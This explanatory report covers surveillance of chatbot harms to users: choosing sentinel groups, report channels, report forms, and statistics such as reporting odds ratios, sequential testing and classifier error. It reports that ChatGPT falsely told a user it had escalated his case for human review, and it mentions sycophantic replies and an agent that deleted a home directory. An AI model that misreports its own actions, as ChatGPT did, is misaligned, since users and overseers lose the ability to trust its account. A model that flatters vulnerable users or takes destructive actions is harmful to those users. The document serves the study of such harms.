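A hypothetical companion app with a million users is about to get an update that makes the companion more affectionate. A team can follow 5,000 users for three months and count how many need urgent psychiatric care. It can choose users with a diagnosed psychotic or bipolar disorder, teenagers, or people from the top 1% by hours of use. The numbers in the table are invented.

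| Group of 5,000 | Crises without the update | Extra crises from the update |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed users | 150 | 15 |
| Teenagers | 20 | 2 |
| Top 1% by hours | 30 | 12 |

The diagnosed users have the most extra crises, but a rise from 150 to 165 could easily be chance. Watching their moods instead might not help, since *Beyond Her* (2026) found that vulnerable users of role-play companions had more volatile emotions than healthy ones. Two extra crises among teenagers would be too few to notice. Crises rise by 40% among the heaviest users, so the team should watch those users.

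The team should choose users by their hours of use before the update, so that the group doesn't fill up with people who became ill first and then stayed up all night using the app. Like Christakis and Fowler, the team should also include some randomly chosen users among its 5,000, to see whether crises rise later among them than among the rest.

A different worry could change which group to watch. The diagnosed panel would be better for detecting replies that only some patients misread. Teenagers would need a separate study lasting years, because a three-month count of crises can't detect a gradual change in what they expect from other people.

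### Harms that call for a different group

A single wrong answer to a medical question can be enough to cause harm, so hours of use are nearly irrelevant for this risk. The people to watch are those taking medicines that are dangerous to stop suddenly, such as epilepsy drugs, and pharmacies can already identify them.

Detecting fraud against older people requires watching a different group. Think Global Health describes criminals who use chatbots posing as real people to win the trust of lonely or grieving people on social media and dating apps. The AI company's customer is the criminal, and the victim may never have knowingly used a chatbot, so a list of the company's heaviest users would not include the victim. A panel of recently widowed people who live alone would be more useful. Many victims stay quiet out of shame, and some don't want to be rescued. One knew that the bot's love wasn't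 real, but it texted every morning, and the victim's children called less than once a month. Banks and relatives would therefore have to report on the victims' behalf.

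## Collecting reports of harm

Once a monitoring programme has chosen which users to watch, it has to find out when one of them is harmed. It may learn this from the company's chat logs, a user's complaint, a relative, a clinician, an online forum, a newspaper or a lawsuit.

Many cases of harm never reach a public incident database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a case must pass first. The harm has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise that AI was involved, and a record has to survive. Then somebody has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, only one in 64 would enter the database. Some cases also pass more easily than others. A sudden death in an English-speaking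 family that talks to the press is much more likely to get through than a slow decline that nobody connects with a chatbot.

The table compares the main channels. The delays are rough.

| Channel | Delay | Coverage | Verification | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chat logs | Minutes, if someone is looking | Every user of one product | Exact record of the conversation, but not of what happened offline | Companies find only what they search for |
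| User complaints | Hours to months | Users who realise that something went wrong | The company can check the account | Misses people who are still deluded, and people who died |
| Relatives and support groups | Weeks to months | People whose families notice and suspect the chatbot | Uneven; some families have transcripts | Favours visible changes, such as withdrawal |
| Clinicians | Weeks to months; years for a search of records | People in care | Professional assessment, but often no transcript | Misses patients who don't mention the chatbot |
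| Public forums | Days | People who post | Almost none | Favours young, male, American and highly educated users |
| News-based databases | Days to months | Cases that journalists cover | Some editorial checking | Favours dramatic cases, and may count one case repeatedly |
| Court filings | Months to years | People with a lawyer and a plausible claim | Documents and sworn statements, which the other side disputes | Favours deaths and severe injuries |

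### Company chat logs

A company can find a harm in its logs only if it looks for it. In early 2025, when some ChatGPT users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. They were not yet looking for self-harm or psychological distress.

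OpenAI has since started looking for signs of harm in chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. Spending five minutes on each of them would take 2,500 reviewers working 40-hour weeks.

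To help each person in danger, a team has to read every flagged conversation quickly, but a random sample is enough for early warning about the product. One or two people could read a sample of 500 flagged conversations a week, which would be enough to estimate the share that contain harmful replies to within four or five percentage points.

People also read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. The reviewers may come across someone in distress, but their job isn't to find harm, so the number of people reading chats is a poor guide to how closely a company watches for it.

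A company can also detect danger and fail to pass the warning on. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of one such failure.

### What happened when Allan Brooks complained

Allan Brooks tried hard to report what had happened during his weeks of mathematical delusion. With his permission, Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Adler (2025) found in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. So software could recognise the problem from the text alone, without Brooks's psychiatric history. This doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag at the time.

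When Brooks realised he had been misled, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, and a few hours later it said that it had submitted several critical flags and that a person would review the case. These claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review and cannot see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. According to Futurism, Adler told Fortune that ChatGPT was so adamant that he briefly wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left OpenAI.

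Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's Support team. He described severe psychological harm, offered his transcripts and warned that other users might be less lucky. After some automated messages, Support explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. Brooks replied that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for someone on the safety or legal team. Support sent a general message about chatbots making factual errors and suggested that he give bad replies a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, with files of excerpts, and again saw no sign that anyone had engaged with the details.

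Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives a huge number of messages and that many Support staff aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis. Still, Brooks was close to an ideal reporter for a monitoring programme because he was articulate, had recovered, and had the complete record. A thumbs-down didn't suit his complaint, since it applies to a single reply and his trouble built up over nearly a month. If Support classed his email as a question about personalisation, anyone who later searched the complaints for psychological harm would have missed it.

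Other users may believe they have complained when they haven't. Adler mentions a man who believed he was messaging OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT before he died in a confrontation with police in April 2025.

Even when complaints reach a company's leaders, no one may connect them with other evidence. In March 2025, the same month that Sam Altman and other leaders received the strange emails, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study with troubling findings about heavy users, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, MIT Media Lab's copy of the Times article. Safety researchers at OpenAI considered nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months. The emails could have been a reason to take the study more seriously.

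### What relatives and clinicians don't hear

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend. In autumn 2024 her parents noticed that she was anxious and sleeping badly, which her job search seemed to explain. She died in February 2025.

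Her parents and therapist couldn't have reported what they didn't know. A search of psychiatric notes, like those at Vanderbilt and Aarhus, would also have missed her, because a therapist can't record what a patient never mentions. Her case also shows why relatives are slow to suspect a chatbot. Sleeplessness and anxiety have many ordinary causes, just as heart attacks did among the elderly people who took rofecoxib.

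After a death, relatives with access to the person's account can provide chat transcripts, which are better evidence of how a problem developed than anyone's memory. Tuquero (2025), writing for PolitiFact, used transcripts from Adam Raine's family to describe how he went from asking ChatGPT about homework in September 2024 to telling it the following March that it was his only friend. But families have little reason to publish conversations that went well, and a few published passages can give a misleading impression of months of chat. Support groups such as the Human Line Project collect accounts from many families.

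### Posts on Reddit

People who never report a harm to a company or a doctor may still describe it online. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a Google language model to search Reddit for such descriptions. The researchers labelled a few hundred posts by hand to develop instructions for the model. They then ran the model with these instructions on a sample of posts from May and June 2026, and picked the 1,000 discussion boards with the highest share of posts about AI harms.

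The model classified 575,000 of the 5.7 million posts made on those boards from January 2025 to June 2026 as describing AI harms. It then sorted them into 12 categories and 47 narrower ones. The computing cost about $3,500, so a small charity or a regulator could afford to repeat the analysis.

"Harm" is a broad term here. About 45% of the posts expressed frustration with a product, often over minor annoyances. Another 82,000 posts, or 14%, concerned psychological distress, and about half of these expressed anxiety about AI itself, such as fear of losing a career to it. Only 5,393 posts, less than 1%, fell under severe mental health crises or self-harm.

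To test the filter, two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 35 described AI harms, a precision of 0.70. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 170,000 of its 575,000 posts don't belong there. Only one of the 50 rejected posts should have been accepted, so the filter caught 35 of the 36 posts in the sample that described AI harms, a recall of 0.97.

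That recall is too high for the full collection, where the model rejected nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 of the 5.2 million rejected posts described a harm, the model missed about 104,000 posts and caught about 400,000, for a recall of about 80%. This estimate depends on a single misclassified post, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 99%.

Posts about AI harms became more frequent throughout the 18 months. Rowe and colleagues examined three trends in detail:

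- Complaints about AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf, rose steeply in early 2026 as companies released more capable ones. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory.
- Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI, many of them from employees whose managers had imposed it, took up a steadily growing share of posts.
- Grief over the loss of an AI companion came in bursts. The largest were in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good.

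Part of the overall rise may come from how the researchers chose the boards. They selected boards that had many posts about AI harms at the end of the period, so they might have missed a board that had many such posts in early 2025 but few by May 2026.

Rowe and colleagues don't demonstrate their claim that their method shortens the detection of harm "from months to days". They show that posts about grief surged within days of a product change, but they don't compare when any harm became visible on Reddit with when a company, a clinic or a newspaper noticed it. They also did the analysis in August 2026, using categories drawn from all 18 months of posts. Someone watching in August 2025 would not have had those categories. OpenAI clearly noticed the reaction to losing GPT-4o without the researchers' help, since users' protests persuaded it to bring the model back temporarily.

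The study also doesn't describe a trend for severe mental health crises, the category that matters most for susceptible users. Rowe and colleagues plan to release their labelled summaries, so another team could count posts about these crises week by week around the sycophantic update of April 2025. If the posts increased before newspapers covered the problem, that would be evidence that such reports can give early warning. The counts would still provide little evidence about people in the middle of a delusion, who are unlikely to describe it as harm, or about older people and non-English speakers, whom Reddit underrepresents.

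### Why news counts are not rates

Two public databases collect news reports of AI harms. Volunteers submit most of the reports in the AI Incident Database, and 123 named contributors account for 84% of submissions. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to pick out the relevant ones.

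Mengesha and colleagues searched two sources, including the OECD monitor, for cases in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage someone who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The OECD monitor had eight full matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

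Most of the apparent increase in incidents was repetition. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event may be counted as a new incident. A single death can make the news when it happens, when the family sues and when the case reaches court. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but a few entries can dominate the estimated number of harms. It had two matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025, yet the estimate rose from two harms to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users have suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

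Even without duplicates, the number of reported cases doesn't show how often chatbots harm their users, because it also depends on how many people use chatbots and how willing people are to report harm. Journalists' interest and chatbot use both grew in 2025, so reports could have risen even if chatbots had become safer.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate exposure separately from harm. For self-harm conversations, they estimated that weekly chatbot users in the United States grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for conversations about suicidal planning to these estimates. They took the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests, where it was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September,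 and 8% after that.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds while the danger of each conversation nearly halved. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". After allowing for errors in their estimates, they found a 59% probability of this pattern and a 10% probability that conversations were becoming more dangerous. The trend was too unclear to classify in the remaining 32%.

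The improvement is limited evidence because it comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models on deliberately difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the same grades applied to real conversations and to every other company's chatbots. The calculation shows more convincingly how misleading a count of news reports can be, since matches in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold in a year when bad conversations may not have doubled.

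### Court filings

A lawsuit can reveal documents that outsiders would otherwise never see. Doe (2026), who says that a ChatGPT user harassed her, attached his correspondence with OpenAI to a court declaration. According to the declaration, OpenAI deactivated the man's account in August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", upheld the ban when he challenged it, and reversed the decision a day later. He kept generating false psychological profiles of her and sending them to her friends, family and colleagues. She alerted OpenAI in November.

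If these allegations are true, OpenAI had two separate warnings about the same man, one in its own records and one from his target. The case also shows a gap in any programme that follows only users, since the person harmed was someone the user was writing about.

Court filings are a poor way to count harm, however. They arrive late, they mostly concern the gravest cases, and each side selects the documents that help it.

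### Yellow Cards and donated transcripts

The few laws that require AI companies to report incidents cover only a small part of this harm. One proposal is to extend the UK's Yellow Card scheme to AI. The scheme is the counterpart of MedWatch, the American system for reporting side effects. An AI version would have let Brooks complain to someone other than the company that made the product. It would also collect reports about different chatbots in one place.

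The regulator would probably need new powers, because general-purpose chatbots are not medical products. It would also need companies to help establish which model a person had been using, since a chatbot has no equivalent of the batch number on a packet of pills. Like other schemes that rely on spontaneous reports, this one could work well for detecting a strange new delusion that is plainly about a chatbot, but it could easily miss a slight rise in depression that nobody thinks to report.

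In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin and colleagues propose transcript donation, which could supply details that a short report leaves out. Researchers could see how a conversation changed over weeks and, with the patient's health records, compare its dates with those of a hospital admission. But the donors would mostly be people who had recovered and accepted that something went wrong. Researchers would also need transcripts from users who came to no harm, because a reply that looks sinister when a suicide followed may be common in those transcripts too.

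Users who have died can't volunteer their transcripts, but Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Laura Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, has urged OpenAI to give researchers access to them. These transcripts could be the most valuable of all, since they may be the only record of a person's last months. They are also the hardest to justify opening, because some people confide in a chatbot so that nobody they know will find out. Asking users for consent in advance, as countries do with organ donation, would avoid having to guess what they would have wanted.

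### A minimal report form

A form has to be short enough for a distressed relative or a busy doctor to finish. Six questions would cover the essentials.

| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| Which chatbot was it, and which model version, if you know? | Companies replace models, sometimes without the user choosing the change |
| When did regular use begin, when did the trouble begin, and when did you first notice it? | The date of a report may be months after the harm |
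| In the two weeks before the trouble began, about how many hours a day did the person use the chatbot? How many of those were at night? | Analysts need a measure of exposure |
| What happened? Tick all that apply: false beliefs, self-harm, dependence, loss of money or work, hospital admission, death, other | Analysts can separate kinds of harm and judge severity |
| Before the trouble, did the person have a psychiatric diagnosis, a change in medication, severe lack of sleep, drug or alcohol problems, or a recent loss? Answer yes, no or don't know for each | The answers may reveal who is susceptible |
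| Are you the user, a relative, a clinician or someone else? Has anyone else reported this case? | Different reporters notice different things, and one case may produce several reports |

Everyone who reports harm should get the same questions, including the one about earlier diagnoses, which the Human Line Project left out of its form for relatives. "Don't know" has to be an option because analysts might otherwise read a blank as "no".

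The form could end with a box where reporters can describe what happened in their own words and an option to attach a transcript. It shouldn't ask for proof that the chatbot was to blame, which few reporters could give. Each report should get a reference number and a reply from a person who has read it.

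## Telling a real rise in harm from noise

Suppose a monitoring programme receives 30 reports of delusions in people who used the same chatbot. Whether 30 is a lot depends on how many people used it and how many of them would have developed delusions anyway. Outsiders often know neither number, because companies rarely publish detailed user counts.

### Reports without user counts

Drug regulators have the same problem because they often don't know how many people take a medicine, so they compare the mix of side effects reported for one drug with the mix reported for all others. The same can be done for chatbots, as in this invented example.

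| | Delusion reports | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 270 |
| All other models | 40 | 1,160 |

Model A has 30 reports of delusions and 270 other reports, a ratio of 0.111. The other models together have 40 and 1,160, a ratio of 0.034. The first ratio divided by the second is the reporting odds ratio, which is 3.2. A reporting odds ratio of 1 would mean that delusions made up the same share of complaints about model A as of complaints about the other models.

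Small counts make the ratio unreliable, so analysts calculate a 95% interval around it. They add up one divided by each of the four counts (1/30 + 1/270 + 1/40 + 1/1,160), take the square root, which is 0.25, and multiply by 1.96. Raising e (about 2.718) to that power gives 1.63. Dividing 3.2 by 1.63 gives the lower end of the interval, about 2.0, and multiplying them gives the upper end, about 5.3. If every count were a tenth as large, the ratio would still be 3.2, but the interval would run from 0.7 to 15.

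*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) says the usual rule for flagging a drug requires at least three reports (some analysts require five) and an interval entirely above 1. Model A easily meets both conditions, but the interval accounts only for chance, and several things besides a dangerous chatbot could produce 3.2.

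Publicity is the most obvious reason reports can rise without a rise in harm. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about model A and delusions, and 20 of the 30 people who reported a delusion did so because they had read it. Without the story, model A would have had 10 delusion reports and a ratio of 1.1. Lawsuits and regulators' announcements can have the same effect, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*.

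A different problem is that the ratio doesn't account for market share, so very different rates of reports per user can produce the same table and ratio. Suppose ten million people use chatbots and the table stays the same. If six million of them use model A, it has 5 delusion reports per million users and its rivals have 10, so model A looks half as dangerous. If only 600,000 use model A, it has 50 per million and its rivals about 4, so it looks twelve times as dangerous.

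The models may also have different users. If model A is a companion app and its rivals include coding assistants, 800 of the rivals' 1,160 other reports might be complaints about broken code. Excluding those complaints lowers the ratio to 1. Model A's users may also already be lonelier or more prone to psychosis, which would raise its share of delusion reports even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

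A surge in unrelated complaints can also hide a real problem. If the company retires model A and 600 grieving users complain, the model's other reports rise from 270 to 870 and the ratio again falls to 1, even though the 30 reports of delusions remain. Cutroneo and colleagues call this masking, and warn against treating the absence of a signal as evidence that a drug is safe. They also advise against using these ratios to rank drugs, and the same advice applies to ranking chatbots.

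### A false alarm among vulnerable patients

Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, shows how telling a real rise in harm from noise can go wrong. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues, 2024) found 94 reports of suicidal thoughts among 30,527 reports about the drug, compared with about 65 expected at the average rate for all medicines. The reporting odds ratio was 1.45, with a confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.77.

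Among reports that also listed an antidepressant, the ratio was 4.45. When the researchers left those reports out, it fell to 1.28, and one of their two statistical measures no longer showed a signal. They suggested that people with depression or anxiety might be at higher risk from semaglutide. Anyone using vulnerable patients as an early warning would have taken this result seriously.

There were reasons to doubt the result even then. News of a European regulatory review may have prompted some of the reports, because the review began on 3 July 2023, eight weeks before the researchers extracted their data. The result also depended on which drug semaglutide was compared with. In European data, *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* found a ratio of 2.05 when it compared semaglutide with dulaglutide, but 0.51 when it compared it with liraglutide. Both are similar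 drugs to semaglutide.

The results for liraglutide were even more confusing. Schoretsanitis and colleagues found a ratio of 1.04 for suicidal thoughts. *Association of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidality*, a review, cites an analysis of American reports that found a ratio of 3.26, almost the same as model A's. Yet in clinical trials, the share of people who had suicidal thoughts was 1.0% both among those taking liraglutide and among those not taking it. For completed suicide, *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* reports a ratio of 18.1, but from so few cases that the interval ran from 7 to 47.

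Researchers made more progress once they could count the people taking the drugs. The Medical Letter describes a study of 2,243,138 new users of either semaglutide-class drugs or another class of diabetes drug. The records came from the FDA's Sentinel System, which covers ordinary patients rather than a sentinel group. The study found no greater risk of intentional self-harm with the semaglutide class. The FDA (2026) also found no increased risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and in January it asked manufacturers to remove the warning from the labels. The high ratio among people on antidepressants now looks like a false alarm.

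### When the number of users is known

A company knows how many people use its chatbot, and a research team knows how many volunteers it follows, so either can calculate cases per person-year (one person followed for one year). They then need to know how many person-years it takes to tell a real rise from chance.

Let b be the background rate of some harm and e the excess rate that the chatbot adds, both per person per year. A team that follows a group for T person-years expects bT cases without the chatbot and eT more with it. If cases occur independently, the count without the chatbot typically differs from bT by about √(bT).

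To limit false alarms to 5%, the team raises an alarm only if the count is at least 1.64 times √(bT) above the expected number. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real excess, it needs the excess to push the expected count a further 0.84 times √(bT) beyond that line. The excess therefore has to satisfy:

eT = (1.64 + 0.84) × √(bT)

Squaring both sides and solving for T gives:

T = 6.2 × b/e²

Halving the excess therefore quadruples the person-time needed, while halving the background only halves it. The rates below are invented.

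| Group | Background (b) | Excess (e) | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users | 0.02 | 0.002 | 31,000 |
| General users | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 3.1 million |
| Susceptible users, smaller excess | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 3.1 million |

In the first row, the team expects 620 cases without the chatbot and 62 more with it. It expects the same numbers in the second row, but has to follow a hundred times as many people. In the third row, following susceptible users no longer has any advantage. The chatbot still adds ten times as many cases per person among them as among general users, but their background rate is a hundred times as high, and the extra noise cancels the benefit.

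The group with the larger e²/b is the better one to watch. If one group's background rate is a hundred times another's, its excess rate has to be more than ten times as high for it to be the better choice. When a chatbot multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, say 1.1, the susceptible group is much better to watch, as in the first two rows. When it adds the same number of cases per person to every group, the susceptible group is the worst one to watch.

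The rule also applies to the earlier companion app example, in which a team could follow 5,000 people for three months. Squaring the extra crises and dividing by the background crises gives 1.5 for diagnosed users (15²/150), 0.2 for teenagers and 4.8 for the heaviest users. The heaviest users are the best choice, but 4.8 is below the target of 6.2, so the team would need to follow them for about four months.

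Needing fewer person-years doesn't necessarily mean getting an earlier warning. Suppose susceptible users make up 1% of an app's million users. Those 10,000 users would take about three years to accumulate 31,000 person-years, and the other 990,000 would accumulate 3.1 million in about the same time. A company that can count cases among all its users therefore gains no time by watching the susceptible ones, although a small research team still does.

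The formula assumes that the team knows the background rate. If it has to estimate the rate from an equally large group of non-users, it needs twice as many person-years in each group, or four times as many in total. Using a wrong background rate is worse, because following more people only makes the team more confident in the mistake. If the true background rate among susceptible users is 0.022 and the team believes it is 0.020, it will find an excess of 0.002 that doesn't exist.

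Rare harms with a low background are much easier to detect. FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026) announced in November 2026 that semaglutide and similar drugs must carry a warning about a rare eye condition. The condition cuts off blood to the optic nerve and affects 2.3 to 10.2 people per 100,000 a year, according to The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026). If a drug doubled a background rate of 5 per 100,000, the formula gives about 124,000 person-years, in which a team would expect six cases without the drug and twelve with it, though the formula is only rough with such small counts. The nearest equivalent for chatbots would be a very unusual delusion, such as the belief that a chatbot has chosen the user to free it.

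### What classifier errors do to the count

A company with millions of users can't interview them all, so it uses a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else it doesn't flag.

If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, using OpenAI's estimate, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, then it flags 63 of the 70 true cases among 100,000 users.

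| Specificity | True cases flagged | Other users flagged | Share of flagged users who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63 | 999 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 63 | 100 | 39% |

Even with a specificity of 99%, 1% of the 99,930 other users are wrongly flagged. That is 999 people, far more than the 63 true cases. At 99.9%, most of the flagged users are still false positives.

The same classifier's flags are far more likely to be correct in a group where the problem is common. If 7% of a susceptible group show signs of psychosis in a given week, then among 10,000 of them the classifier correctly flags 630 people and wrongly flags 93, so 87% of those flagged are true cases. This is an advantage of monitoring susceptible users, but it may be smaller in practice. People with a history of psychosis probably talk about it more than others do, even when they are well, and a classifier could mistake that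 for a relapse.

When a classifier screens a general population, most of its flags are errors, so a small change in the error rate can look like a change in users' health. With a million users and a specificity of 99%, the classifier flags about 10,600 people a week. If an update lowers the specificity to 98.8%, it flags about 12,600, and distress seems to have risen by a fifth. If the update instead raises the specificity to 99.9%, the count falls by 85%, and the company could report a large improvement in good faith, even if users' health hasn't changed. With specificity steady at 99%, a doubling in the number of people with psychosis or mania would raise the count by only 6%. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its tools change.

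*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes how American researchers tested a new monitoring system on two whooping cough vaccines. Earlier studies had shown that the newer vaccine caused fewer seizures, but the system showed the opposite. Health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the years, so they recorded more cases when the newer vaccine was in use. The researchers got the right answer only after they adjusted for this trend.

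A company can guard against this by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored conversations for a few weeks. It can also have people check a random sample. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to combine a few careful human labels with many automatic ones.

In an invented example, a classifier judges the replies in 10,000 sensitive conversations each week and marks 12% of the conversations as harmful. Clinicians read another 500, chosen at random, and find harmful replies in 9%. The classifier marks 13% of the same 500, so it overcounts by about four percentage points. Subtracting that from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 8%. If an update makes the classifier stricter, it will also overcount by more in the clinicians' sample, and the correction will grow to match. The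 estimate is right on average however bad the classifier is, but a poor classifier makes it less precise.

The method raises an alarm when the running average since monitoring began clearly exceeds the rate measured beforehand by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The tolerance matters because, as *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues, a monitor should ignore changes that don't make a model perform worse. That paper developed an earlier version of the method.

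Zhang and colleagues tested their method on image recognition, language models and telecommunications, but not on harm to users. Its running average would be slow to show a late rise in harm. After 50 weeks at 8%, a week at 16% raises the average only to 8.2%, so the company should restart it with each new model. The method also depends on the human labels, and when OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

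Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a more ambitious model that would continually estimate how much risk comes from an AI system's data, hardware and algorithms. But their worked example uses assumed values, and the model doesn't yet offer a way to count harmed users.

### Looking often and looking everywhere

A monitoring team that checks its data every month risks a false alarm each time. Suppose a clinic network normally sees ten psychiatric admissions a month among the chatbot users it follows, and sets its alarm level at 16. If nothing has changed, the chance of 16 or more admissions in a given month is just under 5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm over twelve such months is 45%.

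Raising the alarm level to 20 lowers the chance of a false alarm over the whole year to 4%. But if the true rate rises to 15 admissions a month, the team's chance of noticing in any given month falls from 43% to 12%. Adding the months together works much better. After six months, the team would expect 90 admissions at the higher rate and 60 at the normal rate, a difference that is easy to detect.

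Sequential testing is a way to add up the data and check them repeatedly while keeping the total risk of a false alarm fixed. The FDA often uses a version called MaxSPRT, which Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, explain in detail. At each check, the team takes the observed cases so far (O) and the expected cases (E). If O is larger, it calculates:

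score = O × ln(O/E) − (O − E)

The score measures how much better a raised rate fits the data than the background rate does. If there are 90 cases when 60 were expected, the score is 6.5, meaning the count is about 660 times as probable at the raised rate as at the background rate. Before monitoring starts, the team simulates many thousands of histories in which the product is harmless and sets the alarm level so that only 5% of them exceed it at one or more of the planned checks.

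Researchers invented MaxSPRT after an older sequential test gave contradictory results about a childhood vaccine. As Davis explains, the older test compares "no effect" with one size of increase, which the team running the test has to choose. Suppose a team expects 100 cases and observes 120. A test for a 20% increase would favour an increase, but a test for a doubling would overwhelmingly favour no effect, because 120 is much closer to 100 than to 200. MaxSPRT removes the need to choose by estimating the increase from the data.

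A sequential test can't correct a bad comparison. Schuemie and colleagues showed this with 93 outcomes that the 2009 swine flu vaccine almost certainly did not cause, such as a bruised toe. They compared vaccinated people with patients from the previous year, checked monthly for nine months, and counted how many outcomes would have raised an alarm. A sound method should raise one for about 5% of such outcomes.

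| Method | False alarms |
|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0% |
| Correction for repeated checks only | 18.3% |
| Correction for bias only | 10.8% |
| Both corrections | 5.4% |

To correct for bias, the researchers measured apparent effects on outcomes that should have shown none, and required stronger evidence before raising an alarm when those effects were larger. A chatbot team could do the same with broken toes or appendicitis, which a chatbot is unlikely to cause. If heavy users of a new model seem to have more appendicitis, the comparison is flawed, and the team should distrust a rise in psychosis of the same size.

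Comparing each vaccinated person's weeks after the injection with the same person's other weeks gave false alarms for only 4.3% of outcomes, without any correction. A chatbot team could likewise compare each user before and after an update. However, people got the vaccine on different dates, and a company may update everyone's chatbot on the same day. Anything else that happened that week would then also affect the comparison.

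Sequential tests also assume that old data stay the same, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out. A company that runs a new classifier over last year's conversations changes counts it has already tested, and the 5% guarantee may no longer hold.

Checking many subgroups raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking many times does. If a team divides users into 20 separate groups by age, diagnosis and habits, and tests each at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one group even if the chatbot has harmed nobody. The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide 5% by the number of tests, so that each group is tested at 0.25%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, but by the same reasoning as before, each group then needs slightly more than twice as many person-years, 13.3 × b/e² instead of 6.2 × b/e².

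A team has good reason to name one sentinel group, one outcome and one period before it sees the data, because it then runs only one test and doesn't need to correct for several. If it searches 20 groups and then presents the worst as its sentinels, it has probably found noise. This mistake is common in drug safety. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 studies, most of which did not deal adequately with multiple tests.

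### A checklist for a claimed signal

None of these calculations replaces reading the cases. Cutroneo and colleagues treat the reporting odds ratio as a first screen, after which clinicians should read the reports to see whether they are detailed enough to assess and have features in common. Model A's ratio of 3.2 would justify a clinician spending a day on its 30 reports, but not a public claim that the model is more dangerous than its rivals. Anyone judging such a claim can work through these questions:

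1. **Who chose the outcome and the group, and when?** A choice made before seeing the data counts for much more than one made afterwards.
2. **How many different people are affected?** One death may appear in a complaint, a news story and a lawsuit.
3. **How many people used the product, and for how long?** If nobody knows, the figure can't show how common the harm is.
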